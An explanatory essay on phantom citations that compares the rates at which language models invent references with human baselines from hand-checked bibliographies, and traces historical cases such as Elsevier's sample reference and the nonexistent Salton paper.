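# Phantom citations before AI: human baselines for judging how often models invent sources

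## What is a phantom citation, and what would a human baseline for it measure?

A phantom citation, also called a ghost reference or hallucinated reference, is a reference to a work that does not exist. In 2025 a paper on computing education cited an article by Andrew Luxton-Reilly, "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", and placed it on pages 36 to 42 of the 2020 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a conference in that field. Luxton-Reilly and the proceedings are real, but no article in the proceedings begins on page 36, and a search for the title finds nothing. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026), an audit that Luxton-Reilly co-authored, reports the case.

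Such references pass a quick check because most of their parts are sound. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in the journal Nature, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine one in which an AI model credited three psychologists with a 2022 review of single-session mental health treatments. The first author does work on such treatments, the other two have written papers with the first, and the volume number fits the year. The DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article, begins like the cited journal's other DOIs but leads to no publication.

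People produced phantom citations long before chatbots did. F. J. Ingelfinger, editor emeritus of the New England Journal of Medicine, warned that cited sources may be "occasionally even imaginary", a remark that Mogull (2017) takes as a starting point in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*. A count of phantoms in AI-written text therefore means little without a human baseline, which is the rate at which people, without AI, made the same error in a comparable task. Both "same error" and "comparable task" need careful definition.

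### Phantom, garbled, misquoted

Suppose Okafor and Brandt published "Reaction times of night-shift nurses" in 2011 and reported that nurses react more slowly after a third night on duty. (The authors and the article are made up.) A later writer can cite it incorrectly in several ways.

| Error | What the writer prints | What a reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled citation: a real work with wrong details | Okafor and Brand, "Reaction times of night-shift nurses", 2012 | The article, after a little searching |
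| Phantom citation: no such work | Okafor and Brandt, "Medication errors among night-shift nurses", 2013 | Two real authors and no such article |
| Quotation error: a real work that does not say what the writer claims | The correct reference, after the claim that night shifts cause heart disease | The article, with nothing in it about the heart |

Medical researchers have long distinguished misreporting what a source says from getting names or page numbers wrong. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) use "quotation inaccuracy" for errors of content and "citation inaccuracy" for technical errors. In one of their examples, a writer cited a source as describing 42 patients when it had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

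Garbled and phantom citations are harder to distinguish. Of the 30 phantoms that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 13 appeared to be wholly invented. The other 17 combined a real title with false authors or other false details, and seven of those named at least one author correctly. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls such a reference chimeric because its parts are plausible and partly real but together describe a publication that does not exist. One bibliography cited Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, with its correct identifier, an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A reader who follows the identifier will find a real paper and may well accept the citation.

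*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, a librarian's essay (aarontay, 2025), lists merging two similar papers into one among the ordinary ways people create phantom citations. Whether a citation counts as a phantom can also depend on who is judging it. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a paper in a dental journal had cited a Nature paper under his name. He had written no such paper, only a preprint with a similar title, and the DOI did not lead to it. Judged by its printed details, the citation was a phantom, but the journal treated it as a garbled reference to the preprint and corrected it, although Naddaf and Quill report that one of the dental paper's authors traced it to a chatbot's suggestion.

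Auditors treat these cases differently, which changes their counts. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks only for titles that do not exist, so it does not count a real title with invented authors. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also searches by title, and found that 11 of 1,915 papers from six years of the USENIX Security conference had an invalid reference of any kind. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) also counts badly mismatched author lists, and estimates that roughly one in twenty 2025 papers at that conference had at least two likely phantoms. The later period and different software must explain some of the difference, but a good part of it probably comes from the definition.

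### What software can and cannot find

Millions of references are too many to check by hand, so large audits use software that searches bibliographic databases. An unmatched reference is one the software cannot find, whether or not the cited work exists. Unmatched references include theses, technical reports and articles in poorly indexed journals, along with genuine references that the software misread.

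In January 2026, the first version of İlter's study reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. İlter took this as a sign of widespread invention by AI, but withdrew the claim in November. İlter had read the bibliographies from the authors' source files instead of from PDFs, checked the doubtful references by hand, and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 939 citations that the first version had called phantoms was among those 13.

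A checker's false-positive rate is the share of genuine references that it wrongly flags as nonexistent. When phantoms are rare, even a low rate can mean that most flagged references are genuine. If 10,000 references include ten phantoms, a checker with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 100 genuine references and at most ten phantoms.

Zhao and colleagues, whose audit covers 111 million references, compare overall rates rather than judging individual references. They treat the unmatched rate from before language models as ordinary noise and subtract it from the later rate. The difference is the excess over baseline. For example, if 1.5% of references went unmatched in 2021 and 1.9% in 2025, the excess would be 0.4 percentage points. This method works only if the noise stays constant. It also can't show how many phantoms people produced unaided, because any phantoms from the earlier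 period are counted in the baseline along with the misread titles.

### Before checking and after checking

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT (released in late 2022), is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. When a model writes a reference without looking it up, it combines the names, title words and journal that its training makes likely for the topic. The most likely combination is often correct for a famous paper but often wrong for an obscure one. aarontay compares this to asking a person to cite papers without checking them.

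A system with a search tool first queries the web or a database, but the model still writes the reference itself, using the results. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three search-equipped models the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for a full reference to each. Only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field, but 83.6% of the individual fields were right, so many of the faulty entries were garbled, with some fields right and others wrong.

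Comparing models with people requires two rates. The generation rate is the share of references a model produces that are phantom citations, before anyone checks them. The publication rate is the share of references in published or posted papers that are phantom citations, after any checking. Xu and colleagues measured something close to both. They had 13 models, nearly all from 2025, write references on 40 areas of computer science, and between 14% and 95% of them were invalid, depending on the model. They then searched 56,381 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found 603 untraceable references among 2.2 million, or about 0.03%. The best model's rate is about 500 times the rate in published papers.

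That does not make the best model 500 times as careless as a researcher, because the human and model references were counted at different stages. An author has usually opened the article behind a printed reference, or at least a database record of it, and co-authors, reviewers and a copy editor may have looked at the reference afterwards. The models were asked for ten, twenty or thirty references on a subject, and every one they wrote was counted. A comparable human test would ask a researcher to write down thirty references without books or a network, and probably not all thirty would exist. Studies of human accuracy seldom do this. The 46 that Baethge and Jergas pooled mostly examine finished, peer-reviewed articles. Zhao and colleagues similarly note that generation experiments probably give an upper bound on what reaches the literature, because no person screens the model's references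 before they are counted.

The reverse comparison, between phantoms in recently published papers and the mistakes people make in unchecked drafts, makes the model look better than it should for two reasons. Human checking has already removed some of the model's inventions, and the denominator includes all the references that people found for themselves. Suppose a model supplies 5% of the references in some field and invents a fifth of those, and authors catch nine in ten of the inventions. About 0.1% of published references are then phantoms. The published rate would be the same if the model supplied only 0.5% of the references, still invented a fifth of them, and nobody checked. A reader who has only the published rate can't tell which of these situations produced it.

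It is uncertain how many phantoms the checking removes. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the phantoms in manuscripts sent to arXiv, a large preprint server, get past its moderators, and that 85.3% of those in a set of biology preprints were still there after journal publication. But Naddaf and Quill quote the head of a reference-checking firm who says that its tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in publications. Both can be true, because the 85.3% figure covers only preprints that a journal went on to publish, while publishers also reject whole manuscripts, including any phantoms in them. The tenfold figure deserves less weight because it comes from a vendor's pilot programmes.

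### From references to papers

An error rate also depends on its denominator. Mogull noticed that most studies of quotation errors had divided the number of faulty quotations by the number of references, although one reference often supports several statements. The four studies that counted both averaged 1.66 quotations per reference. At that ratio, ten faulty quotations in a sample with 100 references give an error rate of 10% when divided by references, but 6% when divided by the 166 quotations.

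With phantoms the usual choice is between references and papers. If each reference has the same probability p of being a phantom, independently of the others, then it is sound with probability 1 − p, and a list of n references is sound throughout with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that a paper contains at least one phantom is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.1% and n = 40, this comes to about 3.9%, so one bad reference in a thousand and one affected paper in 26 can describe the same literature. With 100 references per paper, the figure rises to 9.5%, even though the rate per reference is unchanged. A rate per paper can also be converted to a rate per reference. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives a rate per paper for the first seven weeks of the year. If those papers had 40 references each and the phantoms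 fell independently, that rate would correspond to about one phantom in 11,000 references.

Phantom citations cluster, because an author who took one reference from a chatbot without looking it up has probably taken others the same way. If 1,000 papers have 40 references each and 40 of the 40,000 references are phantoms, the per-reference rate is 0.1% however the phantoms are distributed. But they would appear in about 39 papers if they were scattered at random, and in only one if they all came from a single careless author's paper.

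Real cases fall between these extremes. For İlter's corpus, the formula predicts about 11 affected papers out of 50, but only four were affected, and two of those contain 11 of the 13 phantoms. For the much larger sample of Xu and colleagues, it predicts about 600 affected papers and the actual count was 486, so the clustering there is mild.

There is an identity that holds either way. Let m be the average number of phantoms in an affected paper, and let n now be the average length of a reference list. Then

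share of papers affected = p × n / m.

In İlter's corpus, 0.144% of references are phantoms, papers have about 180 references each, and affected papers contain an average of 3.25 phantoms. That means 8% of papers, or four in 50, contain at least one. Without the average number of phantoms per affected paper, or the raw counts needed to calculate it, nobody can safely convert one study's per-paper rate into a per-reference rate to compare with another study's.

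### What the human record can measure

The evidence from before language models comes from accidental phantoms, from deliberate fictitious entries, and from hoaxes and frauds. These bear on different quantities.

Accidental phantoms are cited in good faith by people who misremember a paper or copy a reference to a work they haven't seen. One possible case is a 2022 USENIX Security paper, published before ChatGPT, that cites a work called "Heimdallr" from another conference's 2021 proceedings. Xu and colleagues went through those proceedings and found no such paper. Anyone who checks a defined set of reference lists can count such cases and divide by the number of references, which gives a natural baseline for the rate in papers published today. Copying complicates the count, because an invented reference can be counted once or each time it is cited. Harzing reports in *The mystery of the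 phantom reference* that nearly 400 articles in one citation index cite a single reference that the publisher Elsevier had made up to illustrate its house format.

A fictitious entry is an invented item that someone deliberately places in a dictionary, encyclopedia, directory or map. Counting these entries shows how many the compilers chose to print, and may also show how long each one lasted. Because the entries are deliberate, the count doesn't measure how often careful people make mistakes.

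In a hoax or a fraud, the writer also knows that the sources are false, but the editor does not. The relevant measure is how often gatekeepers let such work through, so this evidence concerns the step between generation and publication. That rate is hard to calculate because the total number of attempts is unknown. Fakes that editors quietly reject seldom leave a public trace, and successful frauds that nobody has exposed leave none. Famous cases can therefore prove that gatekeepers fail, but not how often. Measuring the rate requires someone to submit a known number of fakes and count the acceptances.

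## How often were references wrong when people checked them by hand?

Librarians and medical editors have counted faulty references by hand for more than a century. A checker takes a sample of references from published articles, fetches each cited work, and compares the printed details with the work itself. Jacob Wolff did this for about 10,000 references in the literature on cancer, and reported in 1911 that nearly 10% were wrong. From the late 1970s such studies appeared regularly, mostly in medicine. Sassen (1992), in *Citation Accuracy in the Journal Literature of Four Disciplines*, a doctoral dissertation in library science, reviews those published up to 1991, including these five:

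| Study | References checked | Share with an error | Major and minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodrich and Roland (1977) | 2,195 from ten American medical journals | 28.9% | Counted by field (author, title, year) instead |
| Key and Roland (1977) | 1,867 from manuscripts accepted by one rehabilitation journal | 53.8% | Counted by field instead |
| De Lacey and colleagues (1985) | 300 from six medical journals | 23.7% | 26 major, 45 minor |
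| Eichorn and Yankauer (1987) | 150 from three public health journals | 30.7% | 5 major, 41 minor |
| Evans and colleagues (1990) | 150 from three surgical journals | 48.0% | 13 major, 41 minor |

The studies followed different rules for checking references. Goodrich and Roland checked them only against the cited work, as did Evans and colleagues, whereas Key and Roland used reference sources when they could not get the original. Eichorn and Yankauer checked only references to journals in their own library and left out foreign-language ones. Key and Roland counted altered punctuation in a title as an error, but Eichorn and Yankauer did not. Sassen considers such differences too large for a fair comparison between studies. Sassen's figures for Evans and colleagues are also inconsistent, since 54 errors cannot make 48% of 150 references (72) wrong.

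The overall error rate is fairly clear, though. In *Technical editing of research reports in biomedical journals*, a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, Wager and Middleton (2008) put the median error rate at 38% of references. Genzinger and Wills, in *Giving Credit*, cite Andrew Booth's earlier summary of 36 studies, in which he saw a clear trend for 25% to 40% of references to be inaccurate.

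Most of the errors are small. Goodrich and Roland found 343 in titles and 163 in authors' names, but only eight in years and one in the name of a journal. In *What Fraction of Literature References are Incorrect?*, the astronomer Abt (1992) looked up 1,009 references from the Astrophysical Journal issue of 1 January 1991 and found errors in 123 (12.2%), mostly in authors' initials. Four of the 37 papers had no errors, while in the worst paper 71% of the references had errors.

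Even a "major" error seldom meant that the cited work was missing. De Lacey and colleagues used the word for errors that prevented immediate identification of the source, but later writers have dropped "immediate". *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*, an essay on Gwern.net about claims that prove unfounded when someone traces them, quotes a 2007 summary in which Nicolaisen reported that 8% of the study's faulty references had errors serious enough to prevent retrieval of the article. In fact, 26 of the 71 faulty references had major errors, which is 37% of the faulty ones and about 9% of the whole sample.

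Other teams defined major errors differently. Genzinger and Wills cite one that treated a wrong year as a major error and another that treated it as minor. Vargas-Origel, Gómez-Martínez and Vargas-Nieto (2001) found errors in 29.7% of references across four paediatric journals, but major errors in only 1% to 4%, depending on the journal.

References contained more errors before journals edited them. Key and Roland's 53.8%, the highest rate in the table, comes from accepted manuscripts rather than printed pages. S. R. Lowry found inaccuracies in 31% of 67 references in letters that the British Medical Journal received, but in only 8% of 248 references in the letters it printed. The journal's editors corrected mistakes they noticed but did not verify every reference. Paul Lichter, who edited the journal Ophthalmology, compared 148 references from four medical journals in 1989. He found no errors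 in the references from the journal that employed someone full-time to check every reference against its source.

A few library studies examined what people know about a work before they look it up. Tagliacozzo, Rosenberg and Kochen (1970) interviewed catalogue users at four libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, who were looking for a particular item. The users had the title right in 70% of 1,588 cases and the author right in only 42% of 1,367. These may be the closest figures on record to a human generation rate, but they measure how often people got details wrong, and Sassen's summary gives no count of readers who were looking for a book that did not exist.

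### References that nobody could find

Counting phantom references takes more than counting errors, because the checker has to report which works could not be found and then show that they never existed. Most checkers did not distinguish works they could not find from works that did not exist. They marked a reference as unverified and looked no further, often because their library did not have the journal.

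Arden White's studies of American journals in psychology and information science show how much the share of unverifiable references depends on the library used to check them. In one study, White could not verify 19.5% of 5,656 references. In another, which shared one journal with the first, White selected only references to journals held by the home university's library, and could not verify 0.1%, or about three of 2,933. The first figure probably reflects mostly gaps in the library's collection. The second may understate the rate of phantoms, because White's selection would have excluded any phantom attributed to an invented or obscure journal.

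Sassen's own study comes closest to separating the two outcomes. Sassen took four references from each of 320 articles published in 1986 in American journals of chemistry, psychology, library science, and English and American literature. Sassen searched for the 1,280 cited works in library catalogues and printed indexes, then at twelve libraries in Texas, and finally through interlibrary loan. This turned up some works that had seemed not to exist. For example, no source listed the journal named in one psychology reference, but a search under the authors' names showed that the reference had left out the first word of the journal's title.

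Sixteen references remained unverified at the end of Sassen's check. Ten were journal articles for which Sassen had an inadequate photocopy or had declined to pay for one. Two more works were listed in reference sources, but Sassen never found a copy of either. Sassen could not establish that the remaining four (two books, a journal article and a technical report) existed, "despite extensive searching in reference sources".

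Four in 1,280 is 0.31%, but with so few cases the exact 95% interval (the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the count) is wide, from about 0.1% to 0.8%. Sassen also skipped references that looked hard to obtain, such as unpublished papers, foreign theses and works from before 1850, so the sample left out obscure genuine works and any phantoms that resembled them.

Abt also failed to find four of the 1,009 references (0.4%). Missing journals can't explain these, because Abt checked only references to eight leading journals. Most astronomy journals did not print the titles of cited papers, so a reference consisted of names, a year, a journal, a volume and a page. In all four cases the volume and page were both wrong, and Abt could not tell which papers the authors had meant. Each could be a real reference with two typing errors or a phantom.

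Smaller samples give higher shares and much wider intervals. Three of these samples come from Sassen's review. A 1999 study by Lawson and Fosker found three untraceable references in psychiatric journals, according to its abstract, which *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis* reproduces. Mohta (2008), in *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS*, checked one issue of an Indian journal of paediatric surgery.

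| Study | Not found | Share | 95% interval | What "not found" covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sassen | 4 of 1,280 | 0.3% | 0.1–0.8% | Existence never established after a long search |
| Abt | 4 of 1,009 | 0.4% | 0.1–1.0% | Volume and page both wrong, no title to search for |
| White, Hernandez and Holt (1991) | 3 of 405 | 0.7% | 0.2–2.1% | "Unverifiable", reason unknown |
| Lawson and Fosker (1999) | 3 of 150 | 2.0% | 0.4–5.7% | "Could not be traced" |
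| Eichorn and Yankauer (1987) | 5 of 150 | 3.3% | 1.1–7.6% | "Not locatable", the team's definition of a major error |
| Mohta | 8 of 114 | 7.0% | 3.1–13.4% | Mostly textbooks and other works that Mohta could not obtain |
| Evans and colleagues (1990) | 13 of 150 | 8.7% | 4.7–14.4% | Team could not identify the work |

The figures at the bottom of the table are poor evidence that references were invented. Mohta could not obtain the works cited in eight references, but nothing suggests that they were unreal. Larger studies have the same problem. Key and Roland could not verify 115 of their 1,867 references (6.2%), Robert Poyer 48 of 2,496 from leading science journals (1.9%), and C. A. Doms 25 of 500 from dental journals (5%). As Sassen reports them, none of these figures separates works that did not exist from real works that the checkers could not obtain.

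Wording can also mislead. Putterman and Lossos (1991), in *Author, verify your references!*, state that 8% of references in two Israeli medical journals had major errors "preventing identification of the cited article". But the checkers had presumably identified those articles, because Sassen's summary of the same study lists a separate 3% as unverifiable.

The share is higher still outside scholarly journals. *Assessment of Consistency between Claims and References*, a study of drug advertising brochures in Saudi Arabia, reports that 39 of 240 references (16.2%) could not be retrieved. The reasons included misspellings, unindexed journals and company reports kept "on file", which may be real even though people outside the company can't get them.

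Search engines have since made sources much easier to find. Genzinger and Wills checked 472 journal-article references in the 2013 volumes of three library science journals and eventually found every one. With none missing out of 472, the underlying rate could still be as high as about 0.8%. The result is also weakened because the two librarians had replaced 14 articles that their own library system could not supply. One reference took them a long time to find because the work had appeared simultaneously as a book chapter and a journal article, under different titles, and the citing author had combined the chapter's title with the journal's name. An automated search for that title in the journal would have found nothing, even though the work was real.

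Sassen's and Abt's results are the most useful, because both samples are large and both checkers kept looking when their first search failed. They suggest that about three or four printed references in a thousand could not be traced. The share of phantoms was probably lower, since some of the eight untraced references must have been real works that were obscure or badly garbled. The data don't show how much lower, because neither Sassen nor Abt asked the citing authors what they had meant.

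### When the work exists but does not support the claim

Several of these teams also read the cited works to see whether they supported the citing authors' statements. Eichorn and Yankauer found that 30% of the 150 references they checked did not match the citing author's use of them. In half of those cases, the cited paper had nothing to do with the author's point. De Lacey and colleagues found misquotation in 15% of the references they checked.

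Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 such studies covering 7,321 references. They estimated that 25.4% of references had a quotation error, with a 95% interval from 19.5% to 32.4%. A major error, meaning that the source did not agree with the claim at all, affected 11.9% of references. Results for individual studies ranged from 6.7% to 83%.

Baethge and Jergas updated their analysis in 2025. With 18 more studies and about 32,000 quotations, they found an error rate of 16.9% overall and 8.0% for major errors. The overall rate was lower than before because they divided the errors by quotations instead of references, not because authors had become more careful. For 22 studies that had counted only references, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations from an average of 1.56 per reference. When they applied the new method to the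 original 28 studies, the overall rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%.

Baethge and Jergas found no trend in the error rate for quotations published between 1984 and 2022. In 2017, Mogull had made a similar correction, considering only original research articles, and estimated a rate of 14.5%. The true rate may be somewhat higher than either Mogull's estimate or theirs, because in the 2025 analysis, studies that counted quotations directly averaged 21.5%, while those where the number was estimated averaged 12.7%. Individual studies also vary so much that Baethge and Jergas would expect the rate in a new one to be anywhere between 5% and 46%.

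Quotation errors can involve invention too. Pavlovic and colleagues (2020), whose abstract appears in *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*, examined thousands of citations of frequently cited biomedical papers. The most common error, found in 38.4% of the inaccurate citations, was crediting a paper with a finding it did not contain. This is arguably the human error closest to a phantom citation, although the paper exists and a reader can discover the mistake by opening it.

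The pooled quotation rates include few phantoms, if any, because Jergas and Baethge removed references from the denominator when a study's checkers could not find the source. In their 2015 analysis, Evans and colleagues' sample therefore fell from 150 references to 137, and Lawson and Fosker's from 150 to 147. Eichorn and Yankauer's sample stayed at 150, which suggests that they eventually found and read the five works they had called "not locatable". If so, their 3.3% measures how often citations were badly garbled, not how often they were phantoms.

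### Why high rates of garbling do not excuse phantoms

In the hand-checked studies, human authors got a quarter to a half of their references wrong, but the errors included dropped initials, altered titles and wrong page numbers, and the works cited nearly always exist. The error rate is therefore a weak defence of language models that invent sources. In Sassen's sample, 372 references contained errors and four cited works whose existence was uncertain, a ratio of 93 to one. In Abt's sample, the ratio of garbled but findable references to unfindable ones was about 30 to one. In White's study of journals in the home library, it was more than 400 to one, although the selection of references exaggerates the gap.

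Whether a model looks more or less reliable than published researchers depends on which human error rate is used as the baseline. The best model that Xu and colleagues tested wrote invalid references 14% of the time. That is about half the 29% of Sassen's references that contained an error, but about 45 times the 0.31% that may have been phantoms. The second comparison is better because it compares similar errors, although it still sets unchecked references against published ones.

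The 16.9% quotation error rate measures how often authors misreport papers that exist, so it doesn't excuse a model's invented papers either. A model can make both mistakes. Its misreadings of real sources should be compared with the human quotation error rate, and its wrong details for real papers, such as those that Rao and Callison-Burch counted, with the 25% to 40% rate for garbled citations. For phantom citations, the closest figure from the hand-checked studies is the 0.3% to 0.4% of references that Sassen and Abt could not find.

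## How did people come to cite works that never existed?

Neither Sassen nor Abt found out how the untraceable references in their samples arose. People have traced a few other phantom references from the citing papers back to their sources. The best documented of these began in a publisher's instructions to authors.

### A sample reference with 398 citations

Pieter Kroonenberg, an emeritus professor of statistics at Leiden University, was reading an Elsevier journal's guidelines before submitting a paper. Their example reference was "The art of writing a scientific article" by J. Van der Geer, J. A. J. Hanraads and R. A. Lupton, from volume 163 of the Journal of Science Communications, dated 2000. Kroonenberg had once had a colleague named John van de Geer, a psychologist, and wanted to see what he had written about writing. He could not find the article. The colleague spelled his name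 differently, and Hanraads seemed to have published nothing else. An Italian journal had almost the same title, but it started only in 2002, and journals in that field usually publish one volume a year. Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors its format. It did not intend to fool anyone, unlike the compilers who slipped invented entries into dictionaries.

Kroonenberg took the puzzle to Anne-Wil Harzing, a management professor who develops software for counting citations. On 24 October 2017 Harzing searched Web of Science, a large commercial citation index, and found 398 citations to the phantom. She left out about a dozen others that omitted an author or gave the year as 2010, the year Elsevier had recently put in the sample. Nearly 90% of the citing papers were in conference proceedings. Nearly two thirds of those were in Procedia, an Elsevier series whose papers are selected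 and reviewed by the conference organisers.

To see how authors had used the phantom, Harzing picked the twenty most-cited papers that cited it, reasoning that these had probably had at least some checking. She could open twelve. The phantom came first in the reference list in six of them, last in three and in the middle in two. The twelfth did not list it, so Web of Science had recorded that citation in error.

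One would expect to find a leftover at the beginning or end of a list, and Harzing found the likely origin on a renewable energy conference's website. The conference's submission template was a complete paper for authors to overwrite, and its references included Van der Geer. Some authors probably didn't realise that the entry was only a sample. Others may have kept it as a model while they typed their own references, then forgotten to delete it. Two of the papers Harzing opened also kept the template's sample book and sample chapter. For Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017), reporters contacted several of the citing researchers, who all attributed it to some kind of mistake.

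The template explains why the phantom appears in the reference lists, but eight of the twelve papers also cited it in their text, to support statements unrelated to scientific writing. Harzing's examples include semiconductors, blood pressure and cancer drug resistance. She suspects a fault in the typesetting or proofing software, and thinks that numbered references made the error harder to spot. A numbering mistake could have the same effect without any software fault. If the sample stayed in the list as number 1 and the real references began at number 2, but the text kept the old numbering, every citation of reference 1 would point to Van der Geer. The other citation numbers in those papers should then be off by one as well, which would be easy to check.

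Software sometimes damages references. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes an audit at Utrecht University that found references with the right authors, journal, volume and pages but the wrong title. The auditors contacted several of the researchers involved and found that the causes were often technical, including errors in bibliography software. Another researcher told Retraction Watch that two similar references had somehow got mixed up, and that the phantom had replaced the correct one.

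Publicity did not stop the citations. By the time of Harzing's *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), Web of Science listed more than 500. The yearly number had fallen, largely because Elsevier had closed the two Procedia series that produced most of the citations, but 19 journal articles still cited the phantom in 2018 and 2019. Harzing could read 11 of these in full, and eight of them used it to support an unrelated statement. In six of those eight it was reference number 1, as the numbering explanation predicts. Futility Closet's *Nonentity* (2021), a short item on a curiosities website, gives a figure of more than a thousand citations but doesn't name the index.

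### Copying, misprints included

Each author who used the template could have picked up the phantom separately. False references also spread between papers because authors copy from each other's reference lists. The best evidence for this copying comes from misprints.

In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003) examined the citations to a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints. One wrong page number appeared 78 times.

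People who make typing errors independently will seldom make the same one. Simkin and Roychowdhury put the chance of an accidental repeat at one in 10,000 for a four-digit page number with one wrong digit. That is much too low, since there are only 36 ways to get one digit of four wrong, but their argument doesn't depend on it. Their paper *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* instead supposes a one in 50 chance that someone who makes an error will make a particular, likely one. About four of the 196 misprints would then be the same likely one, but 78 were.

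The simplest estimate of copying takes two numbers, the total number of misprints T (196) and the number of distinct misprints D (45). At least T − D = 151 citers repeated someone else's error, so they presumably copied the reference. If the other 45 all took their details from the original paper, the share who consulted it is

D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 23%.

People who misprint references may not be typical of people who cite. In *An introduction to the theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury address this by counting copies. A misprinted reference looks like any other to someone copying it, so it should be copied as often as a correct one. The 45 original misprints led to 151 copies, or about 3.4 each. If each citation taken from the original paper also led to an average of 3.4 copies, then one citation in 4.4 came from the original, which is again 23%.

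This is still slightly too high, because people who copy a reference can add misprints of their own. In the full model, each new citer finds the reference in an earlier paper's list. With probability R the citer goes to the original for the details, and otherwise copies them. Either way, the citer introduces a new misprint with probability M. A new citation is therefore wrong if the citer makes a fresh error, or faithfully copies an old one. Once the share of wrong citations, s, has settled down,

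s = M + (1 − R)(1 − M)s.

Here M is about 45/4,300, or 1.0%, and s is 196/4,300, or 4.6%, so R is 22%. But the first citation was presumably correct, and misprints take time to build up. Allowing for this lowers R to 17%. These figures are the source of the often repeated claim that only about 20% of citers read the original.

The follow-up covered twelve well-known physics papers. D/T ranged from 12% to 58%, and if R was the same for all twelve, its most likely value was around 18%, with a 95% probability that it was below 34%. Not every repeated misprint was copied from someone else. A few authors had repeated their own errors in later papers, and adjusting for shared authors raises the 23% for Kosterlitz and Thouless to 29%. Simkin and Roychowdhury also checked 88 of the misprints against the citing articles and found that the index had introduced 16 of them. Famous papers are also extreme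 cases, because a little-cited paper appears in few reference lists that anyone could copy from. For the average citation to a paper in the journal Physical Review D, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that about a third of citers had consulted the original.

None of this measures reading directly, because a scientist can read a paper and then copy the reference from someone else's list to save typing. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, and that anyone who had used a faulty reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the error. They also defined a "reader" generously, as someone who had at least consulted the original or another trusted source for the reference details. In the follow-up, they conceded that they could not rigorously prove that copiers had not read the paper, but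 defended the assumption as the simplest one.

The concession seems right, since a physicist who studied Kosterlitz and Thouless as a student might well copy the reference twenty years later without opening the paper again. The misprints are strong evidence that most citers copied the reference, but weak evidence of how many had never read the paper. A newsletter of the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2003) reported that a physicist who had studied citation statistics thought 50% was closer to the truth.

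A commenter in *Scientists Don't Read the Papers They Cite*, a Slashdot discussion of the first paper, raised a different objection, that people who read what they cite are probably also careful typists, so careless people account for a disproportionate share of the misprints. This matters little within the model, because the estimate depends on how often people copied each misprint and hardly at all on who made it first.

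Other studies had detected copying through errors in titles and quotations rather than page numbers. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe one in which Broadus looked at 148 papers that cited both a renowned book and an article whose title the book had misquoted. Thirty-four of them (23%) made the same error. In another, Hoerman and Nowicke found seven papers that repeated a quotation from an earlier study, six of them with all three distortions the study had introduced. Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard* recounts a more recent case in which 21 papers copied an incorrect citation in identical form from a much-cited 2012 article about errors in social science.

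Phantom citations persist through copying because only someone who looks for the original can discover that it doesn't exist. Copying can also turn an obscure source into a phantom. According to a Retraction Watch reader who worked in music information retrieval, an influential doctoral thesis cited an unpublished 1999 poster as if it were a paper, and others then cited the "paper" hundreds of times. Citations misspelled the name of one author, David Perrott, as Perot, Perrot and Parrot, and gave a key duration from the poster as anything from 50 to 450 milliseconds. People in the field eventually invited the poster's authors to write a proper article, which was published in 2008.

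### Merged papers and mistaken authors

Gerard Salton was for decades the leading researcher in information retrieval, the study of search systems. Authors often credit him with a 1975 overview called "A Vector Space Model for Information Retrieval". (The model represents documents and queries as lists of numbers so a computer can measure how similar they are.) Dubin (2004) showed in *The Most Influential Paper Gerard Salton Never Wrote* that no such overview exists. People had confused two articles on choosing index terms, which Salton and his colleagues published in different journals in 1975. Some citations place the phantom in one journal and some in the other.

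Dubin names ten works that cite the nonexistent paper. Salton's colleagues wrote several of them, and two list Salton as a co-author. Those two appeared close to or shortly after his death in 1995, and Dubin does not blame him for the mistake. It was an easy mistake for experts to make because they knew that the model was Salton's and assumed that he had set it out around 1975. But according to Dubin, Salton first called it a retrieval model in print in 1979 and first described it in full in a 1989 book.

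The phantom *A vector space model for information retrieval* is hard to classify because it closely resembles a real paper. BibBase places it on pages 613 to 620 of Communications of the ACM, volume 18, issue 11, where *A Vector Space Model for Automatic Indexing* by Salton, Wong and Yang (1975) appears. Judged by its volume and pages, the reference is just a garbled citation of that article. But a reader who follows it will find an article about indexing instead of the overview the citing author had in mind, so many of these citations are also quotation errors.

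An abstract can create a phantom author in a similar way. In 1887 Hlava's *O úplavici. Předběžné sdělení* reported experiments in which he infected cats with amoebic dysentery. *O úplavici* is Czech for "On dysentery", but a writer who summarised the paper for German readers took it for the author's name. Later writers copied the mistake and cited a Dr O. Uplavici for half a century, until the parasitologist Clifford Dobell corrected it in the late 1930s. By then, according to Hektoen International (2019), some scientists had reportedly corresponded with Dr Uplavici and visited his laboratory. The paper was real, so these citations were garbled rather than invented, but few readers outside Bohemia could have checked the original.

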